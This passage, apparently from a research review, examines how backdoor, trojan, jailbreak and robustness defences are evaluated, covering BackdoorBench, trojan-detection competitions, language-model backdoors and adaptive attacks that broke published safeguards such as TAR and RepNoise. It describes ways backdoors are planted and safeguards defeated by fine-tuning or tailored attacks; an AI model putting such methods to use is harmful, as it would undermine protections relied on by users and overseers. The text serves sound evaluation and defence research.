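A shared benchmark could spare researchers much of this work. The best known is BackdoorBench, which first appeared in 2022 and had grown much larger by 2024 (Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*). It provides common code for every step from poisoning the data to scoring the result. Its website has a leaderboard and offers the poisoned datasets and trained models, so a team can test a new defence on the same models used to test earlier ones.

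The toolbox grew quickly, from 8 attacks and 9 defences in the first version to 20 attacks and 32 defences in July 2024, but the main published comparison still covers only 12 attacks and 16 of the 32 defences, on four datasets, four models and five poisoning rates. Its total of 11,492 tests is the same as Wu and colleagues reported in January 2024, when the toolbox held 16 attacks and 27 defences.

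In the benchmark, most defences easily removed BadNets, the most popular attack. Blended is just as old, but most defences struggled to remove it on all four datasets. An attack's age is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty, and using old attacks is less harmful than it sounds if Blended is among them. Most defences also did clearly worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three simpler datasets. This agrees with what Abad and colleagues later found on larger images.

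Poisoning more of the data can make a backdoor easier to remove. Models often learn poisoned images faster than clean ones, so ABL sets aside the images that the model learns first and later makes the model unlearn them. In one test on CIFAR-10, ABL set aside 500 images. When the attacker had poisoned 5% of the data, all 500 were clean, so ABL had nothing useful to unlearn. At 10%, all 500 were poisoned. Whether a paper reports that ABL works can therefore depend on which poisoning rate it tests.

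Abad and colleagues argue that the low poisoning rates in many papers make defences look better than they are, but their own results contradict this for some defences. On CIFAR-100, as the poisoning rate rose from 0.5% to 20%, attack success after Metasift rose from 8% to 68%, while attack success after PDB fell from 34% to 21%. The hardest poisoning rate differs between defences, so a fair comparison needs several.

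BackdoorBench also offers a combined score, the defence effectiveness rate:

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{CA}}) + 1}{2}$$

where $\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}$ is the fall in attack success and $\Delta_{\mathrm{CA}}$ is the fall in clean accuracy. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. Suppose another reduces attack success from 100% to 0% but also reduces accuracy on a ten-class problem from 93% to 10%, the level of guessing. It scores 0.585, so a ruined model ranks above an untouched one.

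The comparison isn't fully neutral. Members of the team had helped develop several of the defences in the toolbox, and the DER comes from the paper on one of them.

Abad and colleagues criticise BackdoorBench for covering few defences and a narrow range of threat models. They count 12 defences, but the first version had 9 and the later comparison had 16. They are still right that coverage is low, since even 32 would be a small share of the defences researchers have published. The threat models are broader than they suggest, as some attackers in BackdoorBench can only poison data while others control the whole training process. But BackdoorBench tests every defence against the same list of attacks, with none tailored to the defence under test, and uses no images larger than 64 by 64 pixels.

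The survey of 183 papers doesn't report how many used BackdoorBench, so it is hard to say how widely researchers have adopted it. It doesn't seem to have become the standard. Three years after its release, Abad and colleagues took the code for their experiments from each defence's own repository, and they still called for a public list of baseline results that every paper would have to include. BackdoorBench also has competitors, such as TrojanZoo, which came out in the same year as BackdoorBench with 8 attacks and 14 defences.

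### Competitions that set different tasks

In a competition, every entrant faces the same backdoored models. Organisers usually call backdoors "trojans". Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, list five major competitions, including their own:

| Competition | Models | Task | Most teams in a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, 2020–2024 | 18 types, from image classifiers to language models | Detect trojans, later also remove them | 31 |
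| Trojan Detection Challenge, 2022 | Image classifiers | Plant, detect and analyse trojans | 18 |
| IEEE Trojan Removal Competition, 2023 | Image classifiers | Remove trojans | 44 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, 2023 | Language models | Find triggers; adversarial attacks | 26 |
| Trojan Horse Hunt, 2025 | Models that forecast spacecraft data | Reconstruct triggers | 217 |

Only two of the five contests asked entrants to remove a backdoor, and a good score in one contest is weak evidence of how well a method would do in another. The organisers of the Trojan Horse Hunt had to create a new task, metric and set of 45 poisoned models because no earlier contest had dealt with data that change over time.

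TrojAI was by far the largest. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran it with the standards institute NIST. Over 27 rounds, the organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*). Teams submitted their software in a sealed package, and NIST ran it offline on hidden models. Entrants couldn't inspect the test models by hand, but they could still fit their methods to the type of task, as in the NeurIPS unlearning competition. Reese and colleagues found that detectors easily overfitted to a round's characteristics and were sensitive to details such as the learning rate used in training.

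The organisers' first metric, cross-entropy, also led teams to spend a lot of time adjusting their detectors' probabilities, for instance by keeping them away from 0% and 100%. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes severely. A detector that gives a clean model a 99% chance of containing a trojan gets a penalty of about 4.6, compared with 0.9 for one that gives it a 60% chance. The organisers eventually made the AUC their main metric, since it depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

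Even the rule for admitting models to the test set affected the results. In a language-model round in April 2024, a trojaned model qualified only if its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The four best detectors separated clean from trojaned models perfectly. The organisers later tried them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst result was close to random guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, the same kind of change typically reduced the AUC by less than 0.05. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but less reliable triggers still matter because they can be enough for an attacker who can try many times.

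For removal, which TrojAI added in its final year, the organisers devised a score called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\mathrm{CA}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{CA}_{\text{before}}}$$

Because it multiplies the two parts, a defence can't make up for a ruined model by stopping the attack. Four invented cases show how it differs from BackdoorBench's DER:

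| What the defence does | Attack success | Clean accuracy | DER | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% → 100% | 93% → 93% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ruins the model | 100% → 0% | 93% → 10% | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Removes most of a strong backdoor | 100% → 10% | 93% → 90% | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Removes all of a weak backdoor | 20% → 0% | 93% → 93% | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The order of the last two rows depends on the score used. DER measures how many percentage points a defence takes off the attack success rate, so a perfect defence against a weak attack scores about the same as a defence that destroys the model. Fidelity measures the share of the attack success rate removed, which makes results for strong and weak attacks easier to compare but gives the maximum score for removing a backdoor that barely worked. A paper's average therefore depends on both its formula and its mix of attacks.

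On TrojAI's image removal round, the best published variant of a method called PSMA reached a fidelity of 0.97, compared with 0.52 for pruning weights. PSMA's designers had trained it on 288 models from an earlier round, half of them with known trojans, and few defenders would have such a collection. Reese and colleagues still describe complete removal as unsolved, because a defender can't be sure that nothing of the trojan is left. They also acknowledge fewer outside researchers took part than they had hoped.

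### Backdoors in language models

In a language model, a trigger can be any string of words, and the hidden behaviour can be far more complicated than a wrong label. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge showed how much results can depend on how success is defined. Entrants received a language model with 1,000 hidden triggers, along with the text each trigger was supposed to produce, and had to find the triggers.

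The organisers used two metrics. Recall measures how closely the submitted strings match the real triggers. The other, REASR, measures how often a submitted string makes the model produce the target text, whether or not it resembles the real trigger. One entrant's results appear in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026):

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
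| Random sentences similar to known triggers | 0.14 | Not reported |
| UAT, the baseline with the highest recall | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, best run | 0.167 | 0.987 |

GCG, an attack common in jailbreak research, found a working string almost every time. Its recall was barely better than that of random sentences, which score above zero because short texts share some words by chance. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that even the top entries in the competition had a recall of only about 0.16. A paper that reported only REASR could make the problem look solved. But an auditor who finds some string that produces a bad output hasn't shown that anyone planted it, and a developer who trains the model to ignore that string may leave the real trigger working.

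Shared materials for language models arrived later than those for image classifiers. Entrants in a 2024 competition had to find "universal" backdoors, strings that make a normally safe model answer any harmful request. The organisers released what they describe as the first collection of models and datasets with such backdoors (Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*). Researchers can use it to compare defences on the same models, but only for this kind of backdoor.

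The broader *BackdoorLLM* (2024) provides a standard procedure for planting backdoors by poisoning data, altering weights, manipulating the model's internal activity, or giving it misleading examples of step-by-step reasoning. It found that even a trigger that seldom works can make jailbreaks much more successful. If so, a removal paper that counts a low attack success rate as a clean result may be overlooking a backdoor that still helps attackers jailbreak the model. The first version mainly compared attacks and offered the results as guidance for future defences, so designers of removal methods had a common set of backdoors before they had a common ranking.

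## What rewards researchers for designing their own tests?

Researchers who propose a safety method usually choose the test themselves, need a good result to publish, and pay for the computing. Each of these can give them a reason to build a new protocol instead of using an existing one. Most of the evidence on how such pressures affect results comes from outside AI safety. Researchers in statistics, bioinformatics and other parts of machine learning have compared new methods' scores in the papers that introduced them with their later scores.

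### New methods almost never lose

Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, searched about 5,100 articles in seven journals for work on supervised classification, in which a program learns from labelled examples to sort new cases. They found 55 articles that compared at least two methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none reported that its method did worse than existing ones. The other 12 only compared existing methods, and five of those named no clear winner.

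About a third of the 43 papers called the new method more accurate in general, another third called it about as accurate but better in some other way, such as speed, and the rest said only that it performed similarly. Sorting the papers took a lot of judgement, and the survey covers a single topic. Still, 43 papers without one reported failure can't be a fair record of what researchers tried. Boulesteix and colleagues admit that most researchers, themselves included, probably have more ideas that disappoint than ideas that work.

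Authors have a reason to keep a losing result to themselves. To get a paper on recommendation algorithms into a leading conference, researchers generally have to propose a new technique and show that it beats some of the best existing methods under one protocol, on a few established metrics and public datasets, according to Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*. They are largely free to choose which ones. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, add that reviewers highly value technical novelty. Both accounts come from people with firsthand knowledge of the review process, and neither is based on a count of reviewers' decisions.

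The two concept erasure papers from autumn 2026 fit the same pattern, since each team's method came out ahead under the team's own protocol.

### How an ordinary method can come first

Suppose a team compares its new method with four rivals, and all five are equally good. Luck then decides which of them ranks first on any given test, so the new method has a one in five chance. If the team can choose from ten independent tests, the chance that its method ranks first on at least one of them is

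$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{10} = 1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

The chance of ranking first on three or more of the ten tests is about 32%, so a results table with three wins wouldn't be unusual. The odds improve if the team has two versions of its method and can report whichever does better. With six equally good methods, two of them the team's own, the chance of at least one first place in ten tests is about 98%. Most of the new-method papers in the survey by Boulesteix and colleagues included several versions.

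Real tests are rarely independent. Two sets of harmful requests may overlap, and two image classifiers may make the same mistakes, so a method that does well on one test will tend to do well on the other. That leaves the team less to choose from:

| Relation between the ten tests | Chance of ranking first at least once |
|---|---|
| All independent | 89% |
| Five pairs, and the two tests in a pair always agree | 67% |
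| Two groups of five, and the tests in a group always agree | 36% |
| All ten always agree | 20% |

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues give a similar example for significance tests. If a researcher tries ten accuracy metrics and reports only those that show a significant improvement at the 5% level, the chance of reporting progress that isn't real rises from 5% to $1 - 0.95^{10}$, about 40%. That figure also assumes the tests are independent. Metrics calculated from the same recommendations are closely related, so the true chance would be lower, though still above 5%.

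None of this requires dishonesty. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams that all have the same promising idea, which doesn't work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth sees an improvement by chance, and the tenth adjusts the method until it does well on its own data. Readers then find two papers in favour of the idea and none against. In the example with five equal methods, even if every team ran a single test and reported it faithfully, a fifth of them would win, and if only the winners published, every published result would be a win.

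Developers also tend to pay more attention to their own method. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) points out that they look for a bug when their own method gives a strangely bad result, but may simply accept a bad result from a rival. Psychologists know the problem of flexible analysis well. One form of it is "p-hacking", or trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. According to *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021), researchers who develop and compare computational methods have discussed the problem much less.

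Nießl and colleagues also measured how much freedom a researcher has. They took a finished comparison of 13 methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients and recalculated the ranking under every combination of four decisions:

- which of the 18 datasets to include (nine options)
- which accuracy measure to use (two options)
- what to do when a method failed to produce a result (four options)
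- how to combine the results for different datasets (four options)

This gave 288 rankings. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one, and four more reached second. The remaining method, Kaplan–Meier, got as high as third even though it ignores everything known about the individual patient.

Five of the 13 methods never came first in any of the 288 rankings, so the choice of protocol can't put every method first. If the methods had been equally good and the rankings independent, all 13 would almost certainly have come first at least once. One method, which uses only clinical information, came first or second in about half of the rankings. Nießl and colleagues also tried changing one decision at a time, keeping whichever option most improved a method's rank. This was enough for eight methods to reach the best rank they had in any of the 288 combinations. Eleven of the 13 needed no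 more than two changes. The accuracy measure and the datasets made the most difference, and the treatment of failed runs made the least.

The same thing happens with well-known AI benchmarks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked about 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first. On another benchmark, Long Range Arena, the model with the best overall score didn't come first on any of the five individual tasks examined. Only six of the roughly 55 models on SuperGLUE ever came first, though, so a selective choice of tasks could make a very good model look like the best one, but it couldn't have done the same for a poor model.

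### Scores in a method's own paper and in later ones

These calculations show what could happen, while Buchka and colleagues examined published comparisons of methods for cleaning up data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. They searched 27 studies for pairs of methods that had been compared at least twice, once in the paper that introduced the newer method and again in a later paper by people who had developed neither. They then counted how often the newer method did better, with a tie as half a win.

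| What counts as one comparison | Newer method better in its own paper | Newer method better in later papers |
|---|---|---|
| A whole paper | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Each experiment within a paper | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

Both columns cover the same pairs of methods, so the quality of newer methods can't by itself explain the gap. Newer methods do seem better on average, since they also won clearly more than half of the later comparisons, but their advantage was much smaller than a reader of the original papers would have expected.

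The figures are rough. Buchka and colleagues did not search the literature systematically, and the person who read off the results knew which papers had introduced a method. They counted wins regardless of size and couldn't calculate confidence intervals because the comparisons overlap. Some of the later papers introduced a third method, and their authors may have put little effort into running either of the older two.

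The cause isn't clear from such a gap alone. In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) tried to find the cause. They chose two pairs of papers, each pair proposing different methods for the same task, and tested each method under the protocol from the other paper in its pair. The methods were PINSPlus and NEMO, which sort cancer patients into subtypes, and SFMEB and MBCdeg, which look for genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another.

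| Method | Under its own protocol | Under the other paper's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Clearly the best | Among the three worst on one of the main measures |
| NEMO | Best or close to it | Still the best |
| SFMEB | First in 13 of 15 settings | Last in 17 of 24 settings, first in 5 |
| MBCdeg | Good, apart from some settings where it failed | Last in 10 of 15 settings, second in 4 |

Three of the four did worse, mainly because the data changed. This is surprising for PINSPlus, because both teams had used patient data from the same public archive. The ten types of cancer in NEMO's protocol were among the 34 in PINSPlus's, and PINSPlus's own paper had reported subtypes with significantly different survival in nine of those ten. Most of the difference apparently came from how the two teams had prepared the data, which few readers would think to check.

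Nothing suggests that the developers rigged their tests. All four protocols seemed well thought out, and the developers gave reasons for most of their choices. One team even made a mistake that hurt its own method, SFMEB. A default setting in a software package inflated the scores of some rival methods, and correcting the error widened SFMEB's reported lead. Nießl and colleagues think developers may simply know their own method and their own kind of data best.

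NEMO, the method that held up, was also the one whose developers had the least freedom to choose a protocol. They reused the protocol from their earlier published comparison of other methods, so they could hardly have designed it to suit NEMO. We would expect this result if a free choice of protocol inflates results, but it is a single case, and Nießl and colleagues warn that four methods are too few to generalise from. These four studies on new methods and benchmarks are also not fully independent, because Anne-Laure Boulesteix is an author of all of them.

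### Weak rivals

Badly tuned comparison methods can also give a team a win, even if it didn't choose a favourable dataset. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found 26 conference papers from 2015 to 2018 that proposed neural networks for recommending items such as films and products, and could rerun 12 of them with reasonable effort. They kept each paper's datasets, metrics and protocol but added simple older methods, which they tuned carefully. In 11 of the 12, at least one simple method beat the neural network. The remaining network was clearly better on only one of its datasets.

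These gains vanished on the same tests, so the choice of test can't explain the change. The original comparisons had either left out the strong simple methods or tuned them badly. The tests in the 12 papers also had little in common. The papers used 18 datasets between them, and some measured accuracy on only the top recommendation while others measured it on up to 300. In most cases the authors didn't explain their choice.

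Metric learning is a useful contrast because its researchers did share datasets. Its methods train a model to place similar images close together, so that a user can, for instance, search for pictures of the same bird species. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found that many papers reported more than twice the accuracy of the "contrastive loss", a method from 2006. When they gave 14 methods the same network, image processing and amount of tuning, the methods from 2006 did about as well as those from 2019. On the bird dataset, the contrastive loss ranked a correct match first for 68.1% of images in the main setting, more than any newer method.

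Shared datasets made it easy to put numbers from different papers side by side, even when the numbers weren't comparable. Some of the low scores for the older methods seem to go back to a 2016 paper that used only a small part of the information in each batch of training images. Later authors copied those scores instead of rerunning the old methods. Another widely cited paper ran its own method on a newer network and compared it with rivals that used an older one. Before any training on birds, the newer network was right 48.7% of the time and the older one 41.1%.

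Lipton and Steinhardt give a similar example from language modelling. A series of improvements had seemed to come from new network designs, but a later study found that better tuning explained them. A design from 1997 performed best when all the designs were tuned equally. They suggest that the causes of such problems may include the field's rapid growth, a shortage of experienced reviewers, and rewards for attention and citations, but they acknowledge that this is speculation.

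### The cost of running other people's methods

Running a rival method properly can take a very long time. One of the neural recommenders took almost five days to train on a common film dataset, compared with four minutes for a simple method that beat it on every measure. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried 50 settings for each simple method. Doing the same for that neural network would take most of a year on one machine. They suspect that such long training times tempt researchers to copy settings from earlier papers, even when those settings were meant for different data.

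Sometimes a published method can't be run at all. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues had to leave out 14 of the 26 papers they examined, mostly for lack of working code or usable data. Nießl and colleagues stopped looking after finding two suitable papers for each task, because so few authors had published code that reproduced their results.

Sharing protocols saves money for the field as a whole, because a team that uses an existing one can copy published scores instead of producing them again. But a single team saves money right away by testing on fewer prompts, and much of the resulting expense falls on other teams. Beyer and colleagues estimate that PAIR, one of the less compute-intensive automated jailbreak attacks, can need 60,000 language model runs for each harmful request. Testing all 400 of HarmBench's text requests would then take 24 million runs, while testing 50 would take only 3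 million. If eight teams each pick a different 50, they use as many runs in total as one full test, but they still can't compare their results.

Saving time and money is therefore a good explanation for small tests and copied baselines, but a weaker one for new judges or metrics, which usually take more work.

### Toolkits and new benchmarks

Many researchers still build new jailbreak attacks in their own separate code, even though HarmBench and JailbreakBench provide shared software that should make it easier to run other people's methods. Beyer and colleagues give several reasons. The toolkits are inflexible, sometimes unreliable, and slow to learn. They are designed to treat all models alike, which can hide problems with a particular model. Researchers also can't be sure that anyone will maintain a toolkit, so they have less reason to add their method to it. Those who do the maintenance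 get too little academic credit to justify the work.

Beyer and colleagues present this as their own experience and cite no survey of other researchers. They do have some technical evidence that the distrust is reasonable. Widely used attack code, including HarmBench's, often failed to filter out attacks that a real user could not have typed into a chat window.

A field can also drift away from shared toolkits, as recommender systems research did. Before neural networks took over, researchers often used libraries that included evaluation code. Researchers working on neural recommenders mostly wrote their own, and some made mistakes in it, such as choosing how long to train by looking at the test data. Language-model unlearning has moved toward shared tools since 2025, as OpenUnlearning has gained users. So researchers don't avoid shared software on principle, and the quality of the available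 software probably matters a great deal.

A new benchmark can bring its creators more credit than software maintenance does. It counts as a publication, and if it becomes popular, everyone who uses it will cite it. Dehghani and colleagues examined papers on improving pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations, and all of them had used GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. Most benchmarks never become that popular, but a team can't know in advance whether its own will. A benchmark paper can also introduce its creators' own method. HarmBench introduced the defence R2D2, and WMDP introduced an unlearning method that later researchers had to compare against.

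By contrast, researchers who just rerun existing methods may find it hard to publish. Boulesteix and colleagues write that many journals show little interest in such comparisons, though readers value them, and Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues say that conferences and journals accept reproducibility studies much less often. A team that has tested a dozen defences therefore has some reason to add a new dataset or metric and present the result as a new benchmark. This motive is inferred from how the rewards work, as none of the researchers cited here asked the creators of benchmarks why they had built them.

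### Reviewers can push the other way

Reviewers don't always reward a new test. Dehghani and colleagues report that reviewers often complain when a method hasn't been tested on some well-known dataset. Researchers learn to include the datasets that reviewers expect, and testing on them becomes almost an unspoken rule. A benchmark can become standard this way whether or not it is good. In recommender systems and reinforcement learning, no benchmark has that status, so researchers have more freedom to fit the test to the method.

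The conferences that publish backdoor defences evidently haven't imposed a common protocol. Abad and colleagues showed in their survey that these conferences accepted many papers that reported the attack success rate but not clean accuracy.

Researchers throughout machine learning face much the same pressure to publish results that beat earlier methods, but some fields share tests far more than others. Researchers who train language models settled on GLUE for several years. Unlearning researchers often use one of a few popular benchmarks, while concept erasure researchers have mostly kept assembling new sets of concepts. Academic rewards can explain why researchers design their own tests when their field allows it, but they can't on their own explain why some fields allow it so much more than others.

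## When does a method need a test designed for it?

Some researchers design their own tests because no existing test can properly evaluate their method. For example, a team that proposes a jailbreak filter has to show that the filter withstands attacks from people who know how it works, and a benchmark published before the filter can't contain attacks designed against it.

### Attackers who know the defence

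*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence has been completely specified, with the attacker limited only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack. The paper compares a final adaptive attack to a model's final evaluation on test data, which is informative only if the developers couldn't adjust the model to that data beforehand.

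A fixed list of attacks loses its value in the same way. Suppose a filter blocks only the 100 attack prompts stored in a public benchmark. Its attack success rate on that benchmark is zero, but an attacker could get past it by changing a few words. Designers who tune real defences against well-known attacks can end up with a milder version of this problem.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions placed in material that a model reads, such as a web page). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none exploited flaws in the scoring.

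Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, so the result doesn't show how much computing power is needed to beat the defences or how often ordinary users would beat them. It also can't show which of the twelve defences is best. The defences had no common evaluation procedure, so the team followed each original paper's approach and added some benchmarks. They state that their figures aren't necessarily comparable across defences.

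A test also has to match what a method is claimed to do. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of burglary-resistant safes. A "TL-15" rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, so the rating is little evidence that the safe would withstand an hour-long attack. Safeguards for language models may also work only under certain conditions. A filter can protect a model that runs on a company's own servers, but once the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filter. A safeguard for an open-weight model therefore has to survive changes to the model itself, which a test of filters doesn't cover.

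Sometimes a shared test is bad. DEEPSEC, an early platform for comparing defences of image classifiers, reported average results over several attacks instead of the worst result. According to criticisms summarised in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), it also tested models under threat models they hadn't been trained for and allowed excessively large changes to the images. A team that used DEEPSEC would have got results that were comparable but of little value. Researchers have an equally good reason to stop using an unlearning benchmark when a simple name filter can do well on it.

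### Tests that look for weaknesses and tests that avoid them

A researcher can tailor a test to expose a method's weaknesses or to show off its strengths. The first kind has a useful mathematical property. Let $r^*$ be the share of inputs on which a defence withstands every attack that the threat model allows, and let $r_a$ be the share on which it withstands one particular attack $a$. Then

$$r^* \le r_a \quad \text{for every allowed attack } a$$

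Each attack gives an upper limit on a defence's true robustness, and a better attack gives a tighter one. As long as the attacker stays within the threat model and the judge makes no mistakes, a tailored attack can't make a defence look worse than it is on the inputs tested. A new dataset, judge or metric doesn't guarantee this, because it can move the score in either direction.

The need for adaptive attacks therefore justifies designing a new attack, but not replacing the rest of the protocol. A team could design an attack against its own filter and still use HarmBench's requests and judge.

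*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case of a test that favours the method. A defence could run the evaluation's judge on every answer and withhold any answer the judge flags as unsafe. It would get a perfect score by definition, even if it let through harmful answers that the judge missed. This could happen on a shared benchmark too, because a defence can use any public judge.

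Researchers can miss weaknesses in their own defence even when they look for them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen defences published at three leading conferences, although the original papers had all attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy worked against all thirteen. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes adaptive evaluation as a prerequisite for credible claims about the safety of language models, but a paper can nominally meet that requirement with a weak attack. Many backdoor defence papers consider an adaptive attacker, but the attacks they consider may also be too weak.

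Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, describe two simple checks that can expose a weak attack when the inputs are images. The attack should succeed more often when it gets more computing power. It should also beat any defence when there is no limit on how much it may change the image, because it could then swap the image for a different one. If a defence still appears to hold without that limit, the attack is probably faulty.

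### Small changes that overturned two results

Qi and colleagues re-examined two safeguards for open-weight models, RepNoise and TAR. Both are meant to withstand fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains the published model further to remove its protection. RepNoise is designed to remove the information a model needs to answer harmful questions. The version of TAR they examined is designed to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons, and that knowledge is measured by accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions.

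They used the models released by the original teams and stayed within the original threat models. Small changes to the test were enough to alter the conclusions:

| Safeguard | Change | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Random order of training examples, five runs | Over 90% of harmful questions refused | At two of three learning rates, the most successful run made the model about as harmful as the unprotected one |
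| TAR | Different random seeds, five runs for each of three attacks | Two attacks failed, one raised accuracy to about 45% | Most successful run above 60% for all three |
| TAR, first version | Questions in the model's usual chat format, with answers read from its full response | About 25%, the level of guessing | Above 45% |

Qi and colleagues also replaced the original papers' training code with a widely used program. This made the attacks more consistent, and the model treated with RepNoise then resisted them no better than the unmodified model.

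The original teams' results fell within the range that Qi and colleagues got when they repeated the attacks, so the reported numbers weren't false. But an attacker can repeat the fine-tuning until a run works, just as a user can repeat a refused request, so a safeguard that usually survives one attempt can be nearly useless against a patient attacker.

None of the changes in the table required much knowledge of the safeguard, but Qi and colleagues also made one tailored to TAR. They noticed that TAR seemed to work partly by making the start of fine-tuning unstable, so they chose settings that avoided the instability. The attack then worked much more reliably. The original test included 28 attacks, but none used these settings.

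The TAR paper had also reported the average result over its 28 attacks. Twenty of them used the same training data with different settings. Only two used LoRA, a way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources, and the paper itself reported that these largely broke the safeguard. An average can hide this. Suppose 26 attacks leave the model's accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 60%. The average is only 27.5%, but an attacker who has read the paper would use one of those two.

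The case studies cover only two methods. A later version of TAR no longer had the weakness with chat formatting, although it had become too cautious about harmless biology questions. Still, the case studies show that two teams with clearly stated threat models could miss failures that a few more runs would have revealed. Qi and colleagues want future evaluations to be both adaptive and standardised, with repeated runs and several metrics. These first two aims may conflict, because adapting an attack to each defence makes the test less standard.

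### AutoAttack

Researchers have come closest to combining the two in tests of image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that somebody has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, a common definition requires a change $\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta) \ne y \quad \text{and} \quad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \frac{8}{255}$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $\delta_i$ is the change to one colour value of one pixel. A computer can check both conditions exactly. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right under every allowed change, and any attack gives an upper limit on it.

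Carlini and colleagues published guidelines in 2019 for testing defences against adversarial attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could get their evaluations wrong. Croce and Hein attributed this to the lack of a reliable attack that worked without being adjusted to each new defence.

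One common problem came from the way attacks look for good changes to an image. Most follow the gradient, which shows which small changes would increase the classifier's error fastest. If the classifier's internal scores are very large, the gradient of the usual error measure can round to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, so the classifier looks robust. Croce and Hein introduced a measure that avoids this:

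$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the classifier's score for class $i$, $z_y$ is its score for the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are its highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 6 and 2, the result is $-4/8 = -0.5$. Multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change the result. For one model, the measured robust accuracy was 79.7% with the usual error measure and 44.5% with DLR.

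The AutoAttack test combines two gradient attacks, one for each error measure, with two attacks of other kinds, one of which needs only the classifier's outputs and no gradient. All the settings are fixed in advance. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds, which matters because different attacks often break different images. If two attacks each break 40 of 100 images, with only 10 in common, the classifier withstands each attack on 60 images but both on only 30.

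Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers. In their main comparison of 49 models, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one, where the difference was only 0.03 percentage points. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight of those.

AutoAttack also changed which defences looked best. Among the CIFAR-10 models in the main group, the defence with the highest reported robust accuracy fell from 68.7% to 36.5% under AutoAttack. A well-known defence from 2018, which trains a classifier on attacked images, fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%. The newer defence therefore went from almost 22 points ahead of the older one to more than 7 points behind it.

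This counts against the argument that every defence needs its own test. One fixed test almost always gave a better estimate than the protocols the original teams had chosen, with a similar amount of computing. Many of the bespoke tests were evidently weak. Still, Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. In the same year, Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Both positions can be right, since a standard attack can expose many poor evaluations without finding every weakness.

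### RobustBench keeps room for adaptive attacks

Croce and colleagues try to use both approaches in the RobustBench leaderboard. They run AutoAttack on every model themselves, under fixed limits on how much an attacker may change an image, and invite other researchers to submit stronger attacks, including adaptive ones. The leaderboard has one column for robust accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

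Earlier efforts had shown why it needed both. The site RobustML had relied entirely on outside researchers to test the defences, but they didn't test often enough to keep it up to date. Competitions had deadlines, so they covered only the best defences at the time.

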